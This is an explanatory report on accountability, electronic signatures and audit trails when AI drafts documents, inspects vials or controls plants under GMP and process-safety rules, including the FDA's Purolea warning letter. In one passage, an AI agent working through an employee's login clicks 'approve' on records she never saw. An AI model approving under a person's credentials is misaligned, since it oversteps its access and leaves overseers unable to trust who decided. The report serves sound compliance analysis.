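# Human accountability and audit trails for AI decisions in regulated manufacturing and process safety

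## Where AI makes decisions in regulated plants, and what the rules ask for

Rules require drug makers, chemical plant operators and industrial machinery builders to keep evidence of their decisions. A drug company must show who released a batch and which test results that person had seen. A chemical plant must show who approved a change to its pipework and what hazards they considered first. Inspectors read these records, and courts may read them after an accident or a recall. AI systems now do some of the work that these records document, such as writing reports, recommending temperatures, rejecting vials and, in a few plants, moving valves. Most of the rules were written before these systems existed, on the assumption that a person makes each decision.

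The two main bodies of rules are those for good manufacturing practice (GMP) and process safety. GMP is the set of legally backed rules for making medicines consistently and to specification. The US version is called CGMP, with a "c" for "current". Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases in plants that handle hazardous substances.

### Why both fields rely on records and names

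Testing cannot prove that a whole batch of medicine is good, because many tests destroy the sample. A laboratory that opens twenty vials to check for sterility learns only about those twenty. For the rest, the company relies on a written record showing that it made the batch in the same way as earlier good ones. After the thalidomide disaster, US law changed in 1962 so that a drug counts as adulterated if its maker did not follow good manufacturing practice, even when nothing is visibly wrong with the tablets. The law also makes people responsible for approving each batch. In the EU, a named Qualified Person (QP) must certify each batch before release, and in the US, a firm's quality unit has the legal authority to approve or reject it.

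In process safety, the same lesson came from explosions. On 1 June 1974 a blast at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. Two months earlier, staff had removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe. The post of works engineer was vacant, nobody with the right training checked the design, and the only drawing was a chalk sketch on the workshop floor. Plants now use a procedure called management of change, in which someone with authority assesses and approves a modification before anyone makes it. The US process safety standard of 1992 requires this procedure, along with written hazard analyses and operating procedures.

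A computer can easily produce many records, but a meaningful signature is harder to get. A signature shows accountability only to the extent that the signer took part in the decision, and the signer's part varies widely between uses of AI.

### Four levels of AI involvement

At the drafting level, the AI system writes text and a person edits and signs it. It is typically used this way for reports on deviations, which are recorded departures from an approved procedure or specification. Someone has to assess each deviation and, if it is significant, investigate. Brice Dreamer, a consultant interviewed in O'Connell's *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape*, gives the example of a quality manager who worries that AI will hollow out her team and who may have pasted a deviation into a chatbot last week for a first draft. When Dreamer's firm asks a room of people who has used AI at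 work, almost everyone raises a hand, but nobody admits to having submitted the output unchecked. Dreamer warns that a generated document can look complete and still be wrong in the place that matters most. Companies have also told regulators that they use or are exploring generative AI to draft regulatory submissions and technical documents, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026).

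Some AI systems recommend how to run a plant but leave the decision to a person, an arrangement engineers call human-in-the-loop. Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals business, uses one called COMPAS at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. One use is the production of 1-butene, a raw material that takes a lot of energy to separate from similar molecules. The company's magazine, Evonik Elements, reported in November 2026 that engineers first built a conventional physical simulation and checked it against real operating data. They then simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained AI models to reproduce the results in fractions of a second. The system reads live process data and shows a recommended operating mode on a dashboard, and the operator decides whether to follow it. Evonik reports that steam use per unit of product fell by about six percent in the first applications.

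In automated visual inspection of medicines, a person sees only the exceptions. A camera photographs each filled vial, a model classes it as good or defective, and the line ejects the defects without human approval. An unnamed drug company raised this use of AI with the European Medicines Agency in a 2024 survey, and the agency noted in its entry that safeguards already inherent in GMP reduce many of the general risks of AI. Adam Cross of the software company Octave, writing in European Pharmaceutical Review, explains that draft EU rules would have firms consider letting a model return "undecided" when its confidence is very low. Whoever sets the confidence threshold decides in advance which vials count as exceptions, and therefore how many doubtful vials a person will look at.

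Under closed-loop control the system acts on the process directly, and nobody approves each action. The best-documented plant is the Yokkaichi works of ENEOS Materials in Japan, which purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Operators at one distillation tower used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes, because conventional automatic controllers could not hold the liquid level steady while also recovering as much waste heat as possible. ENEOS and the automation company Yokogawa turned to reinforcement learning, a method in which software finds by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* sets out the steps:

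1. Engineers built a simulator from real plant data and trained the model on it, sending it back for more training if they could not explain its behaviour.
2. For six months operators reviewed the model's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system by hand.
3. The model then took over the valves, within fixed limits, while the existing alarms and interlocks (automatic devices that block or stop an unsafe action) stayed active. Operators could switch it off.

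The first long run lasted 35 days in early 2022, with no manual takeover and no off-specification product. ENEOS formally adopted the system in March 2023, and Yokogawa (2023) reported that steam use and the related CO₂ emissions were 40 percent lower than under manual control. The model has now run for more than four years. All of this comes from the supplier and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article, so the figures deserve some caution. The model only advised for six months before ENEOS let it act. The level of involvement depends on how the plant uses a model, and somebody has to authorise a move to a higher level.

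### How far plants use AI

Headline figures from recent surveys do not fit neatly into these four levels, and companies that sell software for this purpose ran or sponsored several of the surveys.

The highest figure for AI use in drafting and other desk work comes from NAEM's *The State of AI In EHS & Sustainability (2026)* (2026). NAEM surveyed 109 companies about their environment, health, safety and sustainability teams, and 94 percent reported using AI tools, up from 5 percent a few years earlier. The uses include research, content creation, data analysis and decision support, so a company whose safety manager drafts memos with a chatbot could count as a user.

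Safety programmes themselves use AI less extensively. The National Safety Council and Wolters Kluwer Enablon surveyed 1,053 safety leaders and professionals in the United States. About 20 percent said they used AI extensively for work such as hazard identification, incident prediction and compliance, and 62 percent said they used it moderately or in a limited way, as reported in Safety+Health's *NSC and Wolters Kluwer Enablon explore use of AI in safety*. Energy and chemicals were among the leading adopters, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Evaluating AI adoption for EHS across US industries* (2026). The survey covers all workplace safety, including hazards unrelated to chemical releases.

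Sphera's *Process Safety Report Insights 2025* (2025) reports a survey of 300 senior process safety professionals in six countries, all at organisations with annual turnover above $500 million. Of these, 24 percent said they already used AI to improve their process safety programmes. The report also gives a figure of 42 percent, as does Jenkins in *Survey results provide insights into process safety challenges in 2025*, but this includes organisations that only plan to use AI.

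AI use in drug factories is harder to measure. The analytics firm GlobalData found in June 2026 that 34 percent of pharmaceutical firms had deployed AI built for a specific function, according to Indian Pharma Post's *AI moves from experimentation to enterprise tool across pharma value chain* (2026). But the main uses it named were drug discovery, clinical trials and medical writing, none of which happens on a production line. In manufacturing, GlobalData called AI an emerging capability, with many drugmakers still running pilots, Pharma Manufacturing reported. Eli Lilly is further along and uses digital twins (virtual copies of a process, kept up to date with real data) at production scale. Cross cites a survey by Octave and the research firm Forrester in which 65 percent of drug manufacturers expected to invest in AI for predictive maintenance within a year.

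None of these numbers is specific to plants where a model makes the decisions and people handle the exceptions. The evidence for closed-loop control comes from individual sites, such as ENEOS and a major Aramco gas facility where, Yokogawa announced in October 2025, several of its control agents had gone into service. More may follow, since AI functions are becoming part of ordinary control equipment. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced that the company's CENTUM plant control system would include AI functions as standard from 19 November 2026.

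Most companies will therefore first face the accountability problem in office work, when someone signs AI-generated text. Closed-loop control is rare by comparison, but a mistake there can affect the process before anyone reviews the AI's output.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People use the terms responsibility, accountability and legal liability loosely, which starts to cause trouble when AI is involved. Responsibility is the duty to do a task. Accountability is the duty to answer for the result, even when someone else, or a machine, did the work. Legal liability is exposure to a court order to pay compensation, or to a penalty, when harm follows.

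Suppose a vial containing a glass fragment reaches a patient. With manual inspection, a worker is responsible for checking the vial, the QP is accountable for certifying the batch, and the company may be liable to the patient. If a camera and a model replace the worker, staff are responsible for running the machine and checking that it still works, and the QP still certifies the batch. Liability may then extend to the firm that supplied the inspection system. Under EU product liability law, a manufacturer can also owe damages for a defective product without anyone being at fault, even if every employee followed the procedure.

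Official texts do not always distinguish between these terms. US drug regulations give the quality unit the "responsibility and authority" to approve or reject materials and products, but this is largely accountability, since the unit answers for work that other departments did. Cross writes that the draft EU rules on AI put full responsibility for validation evidence on the drug manufacturer, even if an outside supplier built the model. That makes the manufacturer answerable to an inspector but does not settle who pays if the model injures someone.

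### Basic terms

The batch record is the full account of how a company made, checked and released one batch. It used to be a folder of paper and is now often a set of electronic records. An audit trail is a secure, time-stamped, computer-generated log that lets a reader reconstruct what happened to an electronic record. If a technician changes a recorded weight from 10.2 to 10.4 kilograms, the log should keep both values, the time and the technician's identity. An identified person makes an electronic signature in a computer system, which links it to a record and states what the signing means, such as "reviewed" or "approved". A signature shows that the person meant to approve the record, whereas a log entry with a user's name shows only that someone's account did something.

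Under GMP, validation is documented proof that a process or system does what it is meant to do. Data scientists also use the word for a tuning step, in which they compare versions of an unfinished model on reserved data. A model that has passed this step may still not be validated under GMP.

The draft EU rules cover static models and would keep adaptive ones out of critical uses. Developers freeze a static model's parameters before use, so the model running a year after approval is still the one that was tested, though the plant around it may have changed. An adaptive model keeps learning from new data while in use, so the version running in June may differ from the one approved in January.

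### The main rules

Most of the rules below apply to AI only because they apply to any computer, machine or change in a plant. The clearest exceptions are the EU's AI Act and Annex 22, a proposed addition to the EU's GMP guide. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* put forward Annex 22 together with revised texts on documentation and computerised systems.

| Rule | Body behind it | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
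|---|---|---|---|
| CGMP regulations (21 CFR Parts 210 and 211) | US Food and Drug Administration | Making, testing and releasing medicines | In force |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | US Food and Drug Administration | Electronic records and signatures | In force |
| EU GMP guide (EudraLex Volume 4), including Annex 11 | European Commission | Making medicines; Annex 11 covers computerised systems | In force; revisions of Chapter 4 and Annex 11 in draft |
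| Annex 22 to the EU GMP guide | European Commission | AI models in the making of medicines and active substances | Draft |
| Process Safety Management standard (29 CFR 1910.119) | US Occupational Safety and Health Administration | Protecting workers from releases of hazardous chemicals | In force |
| Risk Management Program (40 CFR Part 68) | US Environmental Protection Agency | Protecting the public and environment from chemical accidents | In force |
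| Seveso III Directive; in Britain, the COMAH Regulations 2015 | EU; Health and Safety Executive and environment agencies | Major accidents at sites with dangerous substances | In force |
| Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | EU | Safety of machinery, including software with a safety function | Adopted; applies from 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act (EU) 2024/1689 | EU | AI systems, with the heaviest duties on high-risk ones | In force since 2024, applying in stages; high-risk duties delayed |
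| Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 | EU | Compensation for harm from defective products, including software | Adopted; covers products sold after 9 December 2026 |

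## Who must sign: named people in medicines manufacturing

Medicines rules require people to sign for particular steps in the production and release of a batch. In the US, most of these people work in the quality unit or check a colleague's work on the factory floor. In the EU, the process ends with one individual, the Qualified Person (QP). Software may do much of the work between these steps, but it cannot provide any of the signatures.

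### One batch under the US rules

Before a US company makes tablets for high blood pressure, someone has to prepare the master record, which contains the recipe and full instructions for every batch of a given size. It lists the weight of each ingredient, the sampling and testing procedures, and the expected range of yields. § 211.186 *Master production and control records* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, requires one person to prepare, date and sign this record and a second person to independently check and sign it. Both signatures must be full and handwritten, or valid electronic equivalents.

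The quality unit must approve or reject every procedure and specification that affects the drug's identity, strength, quality or purity (§ 211.22, *Responsibilities of quality control unit*). The departments concerned must draft, review and approve the written production procedures, and the quality unit must also review and approve them (§ 211.100).

When production starts, the company copies the master record for that batch. Under § 211.188 *Batch production and control records*, someone has to check the copy for accuracy, date it and sign it. During a 2008 revision of the rules, one commenter asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to drop this signature when a computer issues the record. The FDA refused, explaining in the Federal Register (2008) that a person must still verify that the system issued the correct record and that the record is accurate and complete.

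Operators then record dates, equipment, ingredient lot numbers, weights and test results in the batch record as they work. For each significant step, the record must identify who performed it and who supervised or checked it. In the laboratory, one person signs or initials each test and a second person reviews the original results. The FDA declined to relax this second review for automated laboratory equipment because there is still human work to review: a person usually starts the test and makes sure the instrument is working.

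Section 211.192, *Production record review*, requires the quality unit to review and approve all production and control records before the tablets leave the factory. If the yield was unexpectedly low and nobody can explain why, the company must investigate that batch and any others that may have the same problem. The quality unit then approves or rejects the batch.

These clauses give the authority to a unit and let the company decide who in it signs. The company must put the unit's responsibilities and procedures in writing and follow them. An inspector checking whether the right person approved an AI-written specification would therefore start with those procedures.

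### Steps that a machine performs

Section 211.188(b)(11), which covers who performed and checked each step, is the hardest of these to apply to AI. If automated equipment performs a significant step, the batch record must identify the person who checked it. A related rule, § 211.68 *Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment*, lets a machine replace the person who does work such as weighing ingredients, adding them to the batch and calculating yields, provided that "one person checks that the equipment properly performed the operation".

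The FDA has been answering questions about this since the early 1980s. FDA's *CPG Sec. 425.500 Computerized Drug Processing* (1982), a policy guide that the agency reissued in 1987, dealt with factories in which the "person" performing or checking a step was in fact a computer. A company could satisfy the identification rule if it met three conditions:

- It documented that the program contained adequate checks, and how the program itself performed.
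- It validated the program.
- It recorded specific checks in the batch record at the first step, at any branching step and at the last step.

The company also had to show that the computer examined the same conditions a human would look for, at least as accurately.

The FDA has said in the Federal Register that the guide never removed human oversight, since a person still had to record the checks. The agency was replying to a comment on its proposal for the present wording of the rules. The commenter had cited the guide, which seemed to let a computer do both the work and the checking, and asked for the freedom to automate both.

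Other commenters made arguments that would apply equally to AI. Some wrote that a validated system with real-time alarms should need no human verification. Another argued that validation is itself an independent check, and a more reliable one than a person watching. The FDA agreed that validation is important but held that confirming a machine's validated status is different from checking what the machine did. It drew on a 1995 rule, in which it had noted that computers malfunction and that this could cause a serious production error.

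Under the US rules, a machine can replace the person who does the work but not the person who checks it. One commenter described a system that scans barcodes to confirm that an operator has picked the right ingredient, and asked the FDA to count the scan as the second check. The agency acknowledged that such a system might be possible but still required human verification.

The malfunction argument works well for a weighing machine that jams or drifts, but less well for an AI model, which can return a plausible wrong answer while the equipment runs normally. A person who confirms that no alarm sounded learns very little about whether the model classified the vials correctly. A version of this problem came up in 2008, when a commenter pointed out that the operator of a fully automated liquid production line cannot see how much of each ingredient went in and has to trust readings from the same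 equipment. The FDA answered that human verification was still necessary but did not explain where the operator would get independent information.

Manufacturers have a lot of freedom in designing the check. The FDA accepts that the type and frequency of checking will vary with the system, and it does not normally expect anyone to repeat every calculation by hand or watch every addition. The checker does not have to be the machine's operator but must have the education, training and experience for the task. For a vial-inspection camera, a trained employee might run known good and defective vials through the machine before and after each batch and sign for the result. That signature would be much better evidence than one confirming that the camera was switched on.

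### What a Qualified Person can delegate

Article 48 of *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires a drug manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person (QP) at its disposal "permanently and continuously". Article 51 requires the QP to certify each batch in a register. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU GMP guide, explains how certification works in practice.

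The company that holds the marketing authorisation (the licence to sell the medicine) is ultimately responsible for the product over its lifetime. The QP is responsible for ensuring that each batch, including any made for export, complies with the law, the marketing authorisation and GMP.

The QP performs the certification personally. Before certifying, the QP must also personally ensure that the site's manufacturing licence permits the certification, that the company has met any extra national requirements, and that the certification goes into the register. Inspectors must have access to the register for at least five years.

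The QP can delegate most of the technical work behind the certificate. Annex 16 lists 21 further points that the QP is responsible for securing, and allows "appropriately trained personnel or third parties" to carry out the tasks. Among other things, these people may confirm that:

- all records are complete and the appropriate staff have endorsed them;
- manufacturing and testing processes are still in their validated state;
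- test results meet the specification in the marketing authorisation;
- the company has evaluated the effect of any change to production or testing;
- investigations have gone far enough to support certification.

The QP relies on the company's quality system for all this and needs continuing assurance that the reliance is well founded.

A QP therefore does not have to read every page of a batch record. An AI system could read the whole record and show a reviewer only the missing entries and unusual values. But Annex 16 refers to delegation to personnel and third parties and does not mention software. The safest reading is that the QP delegates the record check to a trained employee, who may use the software but is accountable for the result.

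Annex 16 also requires QPs to have detailed knowledge of the steps they take responsibility for, and to keep up their training on production processes and technical advances. A QP who did not know that a model had started rejecting vials, or how the company tests the model, would struggle to meet that standard.

QPs need the most judgment when handling deviations. A QP may certify a batch after an unexpected deviation if the product still meets its registered specifications. The company has to investigate thoroughly and correct the root cause, and a risk assessment must conclude that the effect on quality, safety or efficacy is negligible. As companies start using AI to draft deviation reports, a QP may be reading text that a chatbot wrote and a colleague edited. If the draft left out an inconvenient test result and the colleague did not notice, the QP's genuine signature could record a wrong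 decision.

Responsibility can also be split between people. If one factory makes the tablets and another packs them, the QP who certifies the finished batch may share responsibility with a QP at the other site. They need a formally agreed document setting out who is responsible for what, including who assesses the impact of deviations. A company that uses AI at only one site would be wise to cover it in that document, since the certifying QP may otherwise not know about it.

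On 3 December 2026, the EU published a new medicines directive, (EU) 2026/2649, which will change the legal basis for these requirements. It enters into force on 23 December and most of its provisions apply from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). InfoEUROPA's *Directiva código de la Unión sobre medicamentos de uso humano* (2026) records that it repeals the 2001 directive. The reform appears to keep the QP, since a February compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) still refers to control reports signed by the QP, now under Article 153. Companies will at least have to update the article numbers in their procedures.

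### Why software cannot sign

The US rules on electronic signatures, 21 CFR Part 11, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997), define an electronic signature as a set of symbols "executed, adopted, or authorized by an individual" as the legally binding equivalent of that individual's handwritten signature. An AI system has no handwritten signature for an electronic one to replace.

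The other requirements also assume a human signer. A company must verify an individual's identity before issuing them an electronic signature, which must be unique to them and never reassigned to anyone else. To deter falsification, companies must also have written policies that hold individuals accountable for actions taken under their signatures, but such policies seem unlikely to deter an AI model.

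Part 11 allows only the genuine owner to use a signature that relies on a code and password. A company could still argue that the word "authorized" lets a quality manager approve software in advance to apply her signature to every batch record that meets a list of criteria, and that the signature would still be hers, like a printed signature on a company cheque. Even if that argument succeeded, section 211.192 would require the quality unit to review the records before release. A signature that software applied automatically would be poor evidence of that review.

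Companies are more likely to run into trouble with AI agents that work through an employee's account. If an employee gives an agent her login details so that it can fill in forms, and the agent also clicks "approve", the system records an approval in her name, although she never saw the document. Part 11 offers some protection by requiring at least two components, such as an identification code and a password, for any signature that does not use biometrics. But during one continuous session, only the first signature needs both, and later ones need just one. If an agent has access to that component, the company can no longer tie the signature to the person. The simplest solution is to give the agent its own account, without permission to sign.

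Each signed record must also show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. Stating the meaning is useful for AI-generated documents because an employee who corrected a chatbot's draft could sign for review or approval. Signing for authorship would be misleading about how the document was written. Part 11 does not require disclosure that AI wrote the text, though a company can require this in its own procedures.

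### The Purolea letter

In April 2026 the FDA applied these rules to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small maker of homeopathic drugs and cosmetics in Livonia, Michigan, that had used AI agents to write its manufacturing documents. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, describes what investigators found when they visited from 28 to 30 October 2025.

The owner told the investigators that she used AI agents to help the company comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created drug specifications, procedures, and master production or control records. Every batch starts from these documents, and a second person and the quality unit are supposed to check them. The FDA found that the company had not reviewed them for accuracy and compliance with CGMP, and it cited this as a violation of section 211.22(c).

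The investigators also found that the company had distributed drugs without validating its manufacturing process, which the FDA requires under section 211.100. When they pointed this out, the owner said she had not known about the requirement because the AI agent had never told her. The FDA treated this as overreliance on AI and did not accept it as an excuse.

By then the company had stopped making drugs. The FDA wrote that if it resumed production and used AI for CGMP work, an authorised human representative of the quality unit would have to review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". It cited sections 211.22 and 211.100 again, along with the adulteration clause of the federal drug law. The company also had to:

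- reply within 15 working days;
- explain how it would verify the quality of products still on the market;
- commit to notifying the FDA before making drugs again.

The agency advised it to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation.

The published letter cites no specific error in the AI-written documents. The violation was the missing review, so the company would have been at fault even if every document had been correct. The validation failure is more worrying, because a review of the documents might not have caught it. A reviewer can check every procedure in a set and not notice that a legally required one is missing. Spotting what the AI left out requires knowing the rules, and Purolea's owner was relying on the AI for that knowledge.

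This case is evidence about using AI for drafting, and is limited evidence about other uses of AI in factories. Nothing in the letter suggests that an AI system released a batch, inspected a product or controlled equipment. Any inspector would have found serious violations at the facility without the AI. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves there, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area directly to the outside. The company released products without testing them for microbes, did not properly test its ingredients, and sold unapproved products for shingles and genital herpes. Its quality unit failed to review batch records before release. The FDA did not describe the letter as its first about AI, so it is safer to call it an early example.

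When the FDA demanded human clearance of "any output", it was writing to one company about AI that helps with work such as developing procedures and specifications. Read literally, the demand would rule out closed-loop control, since nobody can approve a valve adjustment every few seconds. For automated production steps, section 211.68 and the agency's 2008 explanation are better guides, and they let a manufacturer adjust how often a person checks. A company could reasonably conclude that a person must clear every AI-written procedure before use but can check an automated step at intervals that suit the system.

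### When a supplier built the model

Few drug companies will build all their AI systems themselves, but the rules give little support for shifting some of the responsibility to a specialist supplier. Under section 211.22, the quality unit must approve or reject products that another company makes under contract. In the Purolea letter, the FDA added that it regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer, and that the owner is responsible for the quality of the drugs regardless of any agreement with a contract facility.

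That passage covers factories, laboratories, packagers and labellers, and does not mention software suppliers. For software, the duties fall more directly on the drug maker. Part 11 applies to those who "use" electronic record systems, and section 211.68 requires routine checks of any computer used in production, whoever built it. Clauses 2.6 and 7.1 of the draft revision of the EU's Annex 11 would make this explicit by leaving the drug maker fully responsible for a computerised system even when a supplier tests or runs it.

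The drug maker can share the work, but it needs the supplier's cooperation to meet its own duties. Much of what it needs from the contract follows from existing rules.

| What the drug maker must be able to do | What it needs from the supplier |
|---|---|
| Show that the system is accurate and reliable (Part 11, 11.10(a)) | Test results and enough information about the model for its own staff to explain them |
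| Open the system and its documentation to FDA inspectors (Part 11, 11.1(e)) | Permission to show the supplier's documents, and help during inspections |
| Evaluate changes to production or testing before a batch is certified (Annex 16, 1.7.15) | Advance notice of every model update, and the right to delay it |
| Produce complete, readable copies of records throughout the retention period (Part 11, 11.10(b) and (c)) | Export of all records, including after the contract ends |
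| Justify its reliance on outsourced work (Annex 16, section 2) | The right to audit the supplier, or access to a detailed audit report by someone else |

Updates are likely to cause the most friction. A supplier that serves many customers from one online model may want to improve it every few weeks, while a drug maker needs the version it tested to stay in place until it has assessed the new one. If the contract doesn't cover updates, the model could change between two batches without anyone at the drug company knowing. The QP would then certify the second batch based on tests of the old version.

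An ordinary chatbot subscription is unlikely to include all of these terms. Their absence may be acceptable for a first draft of a procedure, because a competent person can check the text against the rules without knowing anything about the model. It is much harder to justify for a model that decides which vials to reject. Nobody looks at most of the vials it passes, so the company has to rely on evidence about the model itself and should secure access to that evidence before signing the contract.

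## How audit trails work, and why they can miss an automated decision

A signature shows that a person approved something at one moment. Between signatures, people change settings, correct typing errors, silence alarms and repeat tests. A plant relies on its audit trail, a log the computer writes automatically, to show what they did. This works well when a person makes a change at a screen, but the main clauses on audit trails may not require an entry when a model makes the change.

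### One entry, from event to review

Suppose an operator is drying granules for tablets, and an alarm sounds whenever the product passes 60 °C. After several alarms she raises the limit to 63 °C. In a system that follows the draft revision of the EU's Annex 11, the audit trail would gain an entry like this one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| User and role | M. Keller, production operator |
| Item changed | Dryer 2, upper alarm limit for product temperature |
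| Old value | 60 °C |
| New value | 63 °C |
| Date and time | 14 May 2026, 10:42:17, UTC+2 |
| Reason | Repeated alarms during batch 0417 |

The change itself triggers the entry. The system takes Keller's identity from her login, so the name is only as reliable as the control over who uses that login. It keeps the old value beside the new one, because a log with only "63" would not show that the limit used to be lower. The time comes from a clock that Keller cannot adjust, and the system writes the entry immediately instead of waiting for the end of the batch. The system cannot determine her reason for the change automatically, so it prompts her to type one.

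The system then stores the entry where she cannot edit or delete it. Before the company releases the batch, a colleague who did not work on it reads the entry. He has to think hardest about the reason, because repeated alarms could mean that the limit was too strict or that the granules were too hot. Her entry could be accurate and complete even if the decision was bad, so he needs to find out whether 63 °C was within the range the company had validated and whether Keller had permission to change alarm limits.

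### Testing the entry against ALCOA+

Inspectors use the nine attributes of ALCOA+ to judge whether data are trustworthy. These attributes apply to the audit trail as well as to the data it protects. A practitioner's blog post, *Draft Annex 11, Section 13*, goes through an audit trail attribute by attribute, and several of the checks below are based on it.

| Attribute | Keller's entry passes if | It fails if |
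|---|---|---|
| Attributable | It identifies Keller, and nobody else can use her login | The whole shift shares one login |
| Legible | A reviewer can display or print it in words he understands | It shows only a code, such as "T4417 = 63" |
| Contemporaneous | The system stamped it at 10:42 from a controlled clock, with the time zone | The system writes its entries at the end of the batch |
| Original | It stays searchable, as it was in the system that created it | The company keeps only a screenshot |
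| Accurate | The dryer really used 60 °C before the change and 63 °C after it | The log shows the number she typed, but the dryer never applied it |
| Complete | The log also shows her other changes, including any that put the limit back | The log drops changes that a user later reverses |
| Consistent | The time and values agree with the dryer's chart and the batch record | The chart shows the new limit in use at 10:15 |
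| Enduring | People can still read it at the end of the retention period | A software upgrade deletes old logs |
| Available | The reviewer, the QP and inspectors can get it when they need it | Only the supplier can extract it, which takes a month |

A company can test most of these attributes when it validates the system. It is harder to be sure that entries are attributable and complete, because that also depends on how people use the system every day. Most of the problems AI causes involve these two attributes.

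### What the clauses require

The US clause is point (e) of *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* in Part 11 (eCFR). It requires secure audit trails in which the computer itself logs when "operator entries and actions" create, change or delete an electronic record. A change must not obscure the earlier information. The company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record and make it available to the FDA. The clause does not expressly require a reason for the change, and it does not mention review. Buta's *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail* calls the clause one of the most under-implemented requirements for regulated computer systems, and says many teams log who changed what, add a timestamp and consider the job done.

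In the EU, the 2011 version of Annex 11 is still in force. Under Clause 9, companies should consider, based on a risk assessment, building into their systems a record of all GMP-relevant changes and deletions. The clause also requires a documented reason and regular review. According to *Content of an Audit Trail* (Feuerhelm, Kwiatkowski, Opitz and colleagues, 2025), Annex 11 and Chapter 4 of the EU GMP guide together set the minimum content of an entry: who changed what, when and how, the original and changed values, and the reason. Under Clause 8.2, companies should also be able to print copies of records supporting batch release that show whether anyone has changed the data since the original entry. Another set of expert answers, *Audit Trail*, raises the problem that some systems give the operator nowhere to type a reason. The operator could then write the reason in the batch record.

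The draft revision goes into much more detail. PIC/S's *Annex 11* is the version published by the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, through which medicines inspectorates in many countries align their rules. Section 12 would require systems to:

- log all manual user interactions automatically (12.1);
- capture who made a change, what they changed, when and why (12.2);
- keep the audit trail switched on and prevent any user from editing it (12.3);
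- let users search and sort the entries, or export them to a tool that can (12.4).

If someone can switch the trail off or change the system clock, doing so must create an entry. Only an administrator who takes no part in GMP work may have that power. Companies would also have to be able to produce a complete electronic copy of the trail that a reader can search and sort, so a locked PDF would not be enough.

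Section 8 of the draft adds a separate log for alarms. Under clause 8.5, the system would automatically record the name of each alarm, when it sounded, when someone acknowledged it, that person's username and role, and any comment about why. Users doing GMP work must not be able to edit or deactivate this log. In the dryer example, a reviewer could use the log to see how many alarms sounded before Keller raised the limit and who acknowledged them.

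None of this is binding yet, and the wording on manual interactions could still change. The consultation on Annex 11 drew around 2,900 comments, as Paris reported in *European GMP Regulations* (2026). The European Medicines Agency's work plan for its inspectors' group (2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending a final text to the European Commission. On 25 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described the revision as a work in progress.

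### Reviewing the trail

An unread audit trail may deter misconduct, but it will not stop a bad batch from leaving the factory. The draft annex would require a written procedure specifying who reviews the trail, what they look at and when. Under clause 12.6, the reviewer must not have been directly involved in the work. Clause 12.8 requires the review to happen before batch release, unless the company can justify the risk of discovering an unwarranted change later. Reviews that directly affect release must be available to the QP when the batch is released.

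The FDA takes a similar position in *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), which ties review of the audit trail to review of the data. If the regulations specify how often a company must review certain data, it reviews the trail just as often. Otherwise, it sets the frequency according to risk. An earlier draft recommended reviewing changes to critical data with each record. The final version calls for review after each significant production step and before release, according to a legal summary on LexBlog.

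Clause 12.7 of the draft says that reading every line of an audit trail may not be effective, and directs reviewers to changes that matter, including errors, omissions and repeated activities. It also makes checking the reason for a change a key part of the review. *Executing the Audit Trail Review* reports that companies' methods vary greatly and that laboratories usually work from a checklist. The draft encourages software tools, so a company could use a program to pick out all changes to alarm limits for a person to examine.

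### What the FDA has found

Data-integrity problems were common enough in the 2010s for the FDA to write guidance about them. The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) reported that the agency had issued a growing number of warning letters about them since 2014. Some companies had disabled audit trails when they were inspected. Others had discarded results, left failing ones unreported, or recorded work nobody had done. Some batch records carried the signatures of people who had not done the review.

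The FDA sends warning letters over serious violations, to companies it has chosen to inspect, so a rising number of letters doesn't measure the failure rate. The trend may also have changed since 2018. The letters are more useful as a guide to what people do with records that are inconvenient to them.

One of the practices on the list is "testing into compliance", which means repeating a test until it gives a passing result. AI could make this easier to do unnoticed. Suppose a vial-inspection model rejects 200 vials, and an employee runs them past the camera a second and third time until the model accepts most of them. A reviewer looking for repeated activities can only see this if the system recorded the first rejection.

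### Decisions that leave no entry

The draft annex requires an audit trail entry for "all manual user interactions", and Part 11 covers "operator entries and actions". A model that ejects a vial or a controller that lowers a dryer's setpoint (its target temperature) by two degrees is not a user in the ordinary sense, and its action is not manual. Read literally, neither clause requires an entry for these events.

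Part 11 does not define "operator", so a company or an inspector could treat the person who starts the inspection machine as its operator and everything the model does as that person's action. A company could then log only the start of the run and claim that this one entry covers 40,000 verdicts.

The current Annex 11, from 2011, has a different weakness: it covers changes and deletions but not the creation of data. A model's first verdict on a vial is new data, so there is no earlier value to preserve. A setpoint change fits more easily, since clause 9 does not require a person to make it. Expert advice on the current annex, in *Events in an Audit Trail and Determination of GMP-Relevant Data*, is to log all quality-critical data changes as well as operator interventions. The current annex may therefore be stricter than its proposed replacement for a model that changes setpoints.

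The gap in the audit trail grows as a plant gives a model more control. At ENEOS, operators first entered the model's recommendations by hand and later let it move the valves. If a drug company did the same, its audit trail would at first record every adjustment under an operator's name, and the model would appear only if the operator mentioned it in the reason for the change. Once the model moved the valves itself, the audit trail could stop recording the adjustments.

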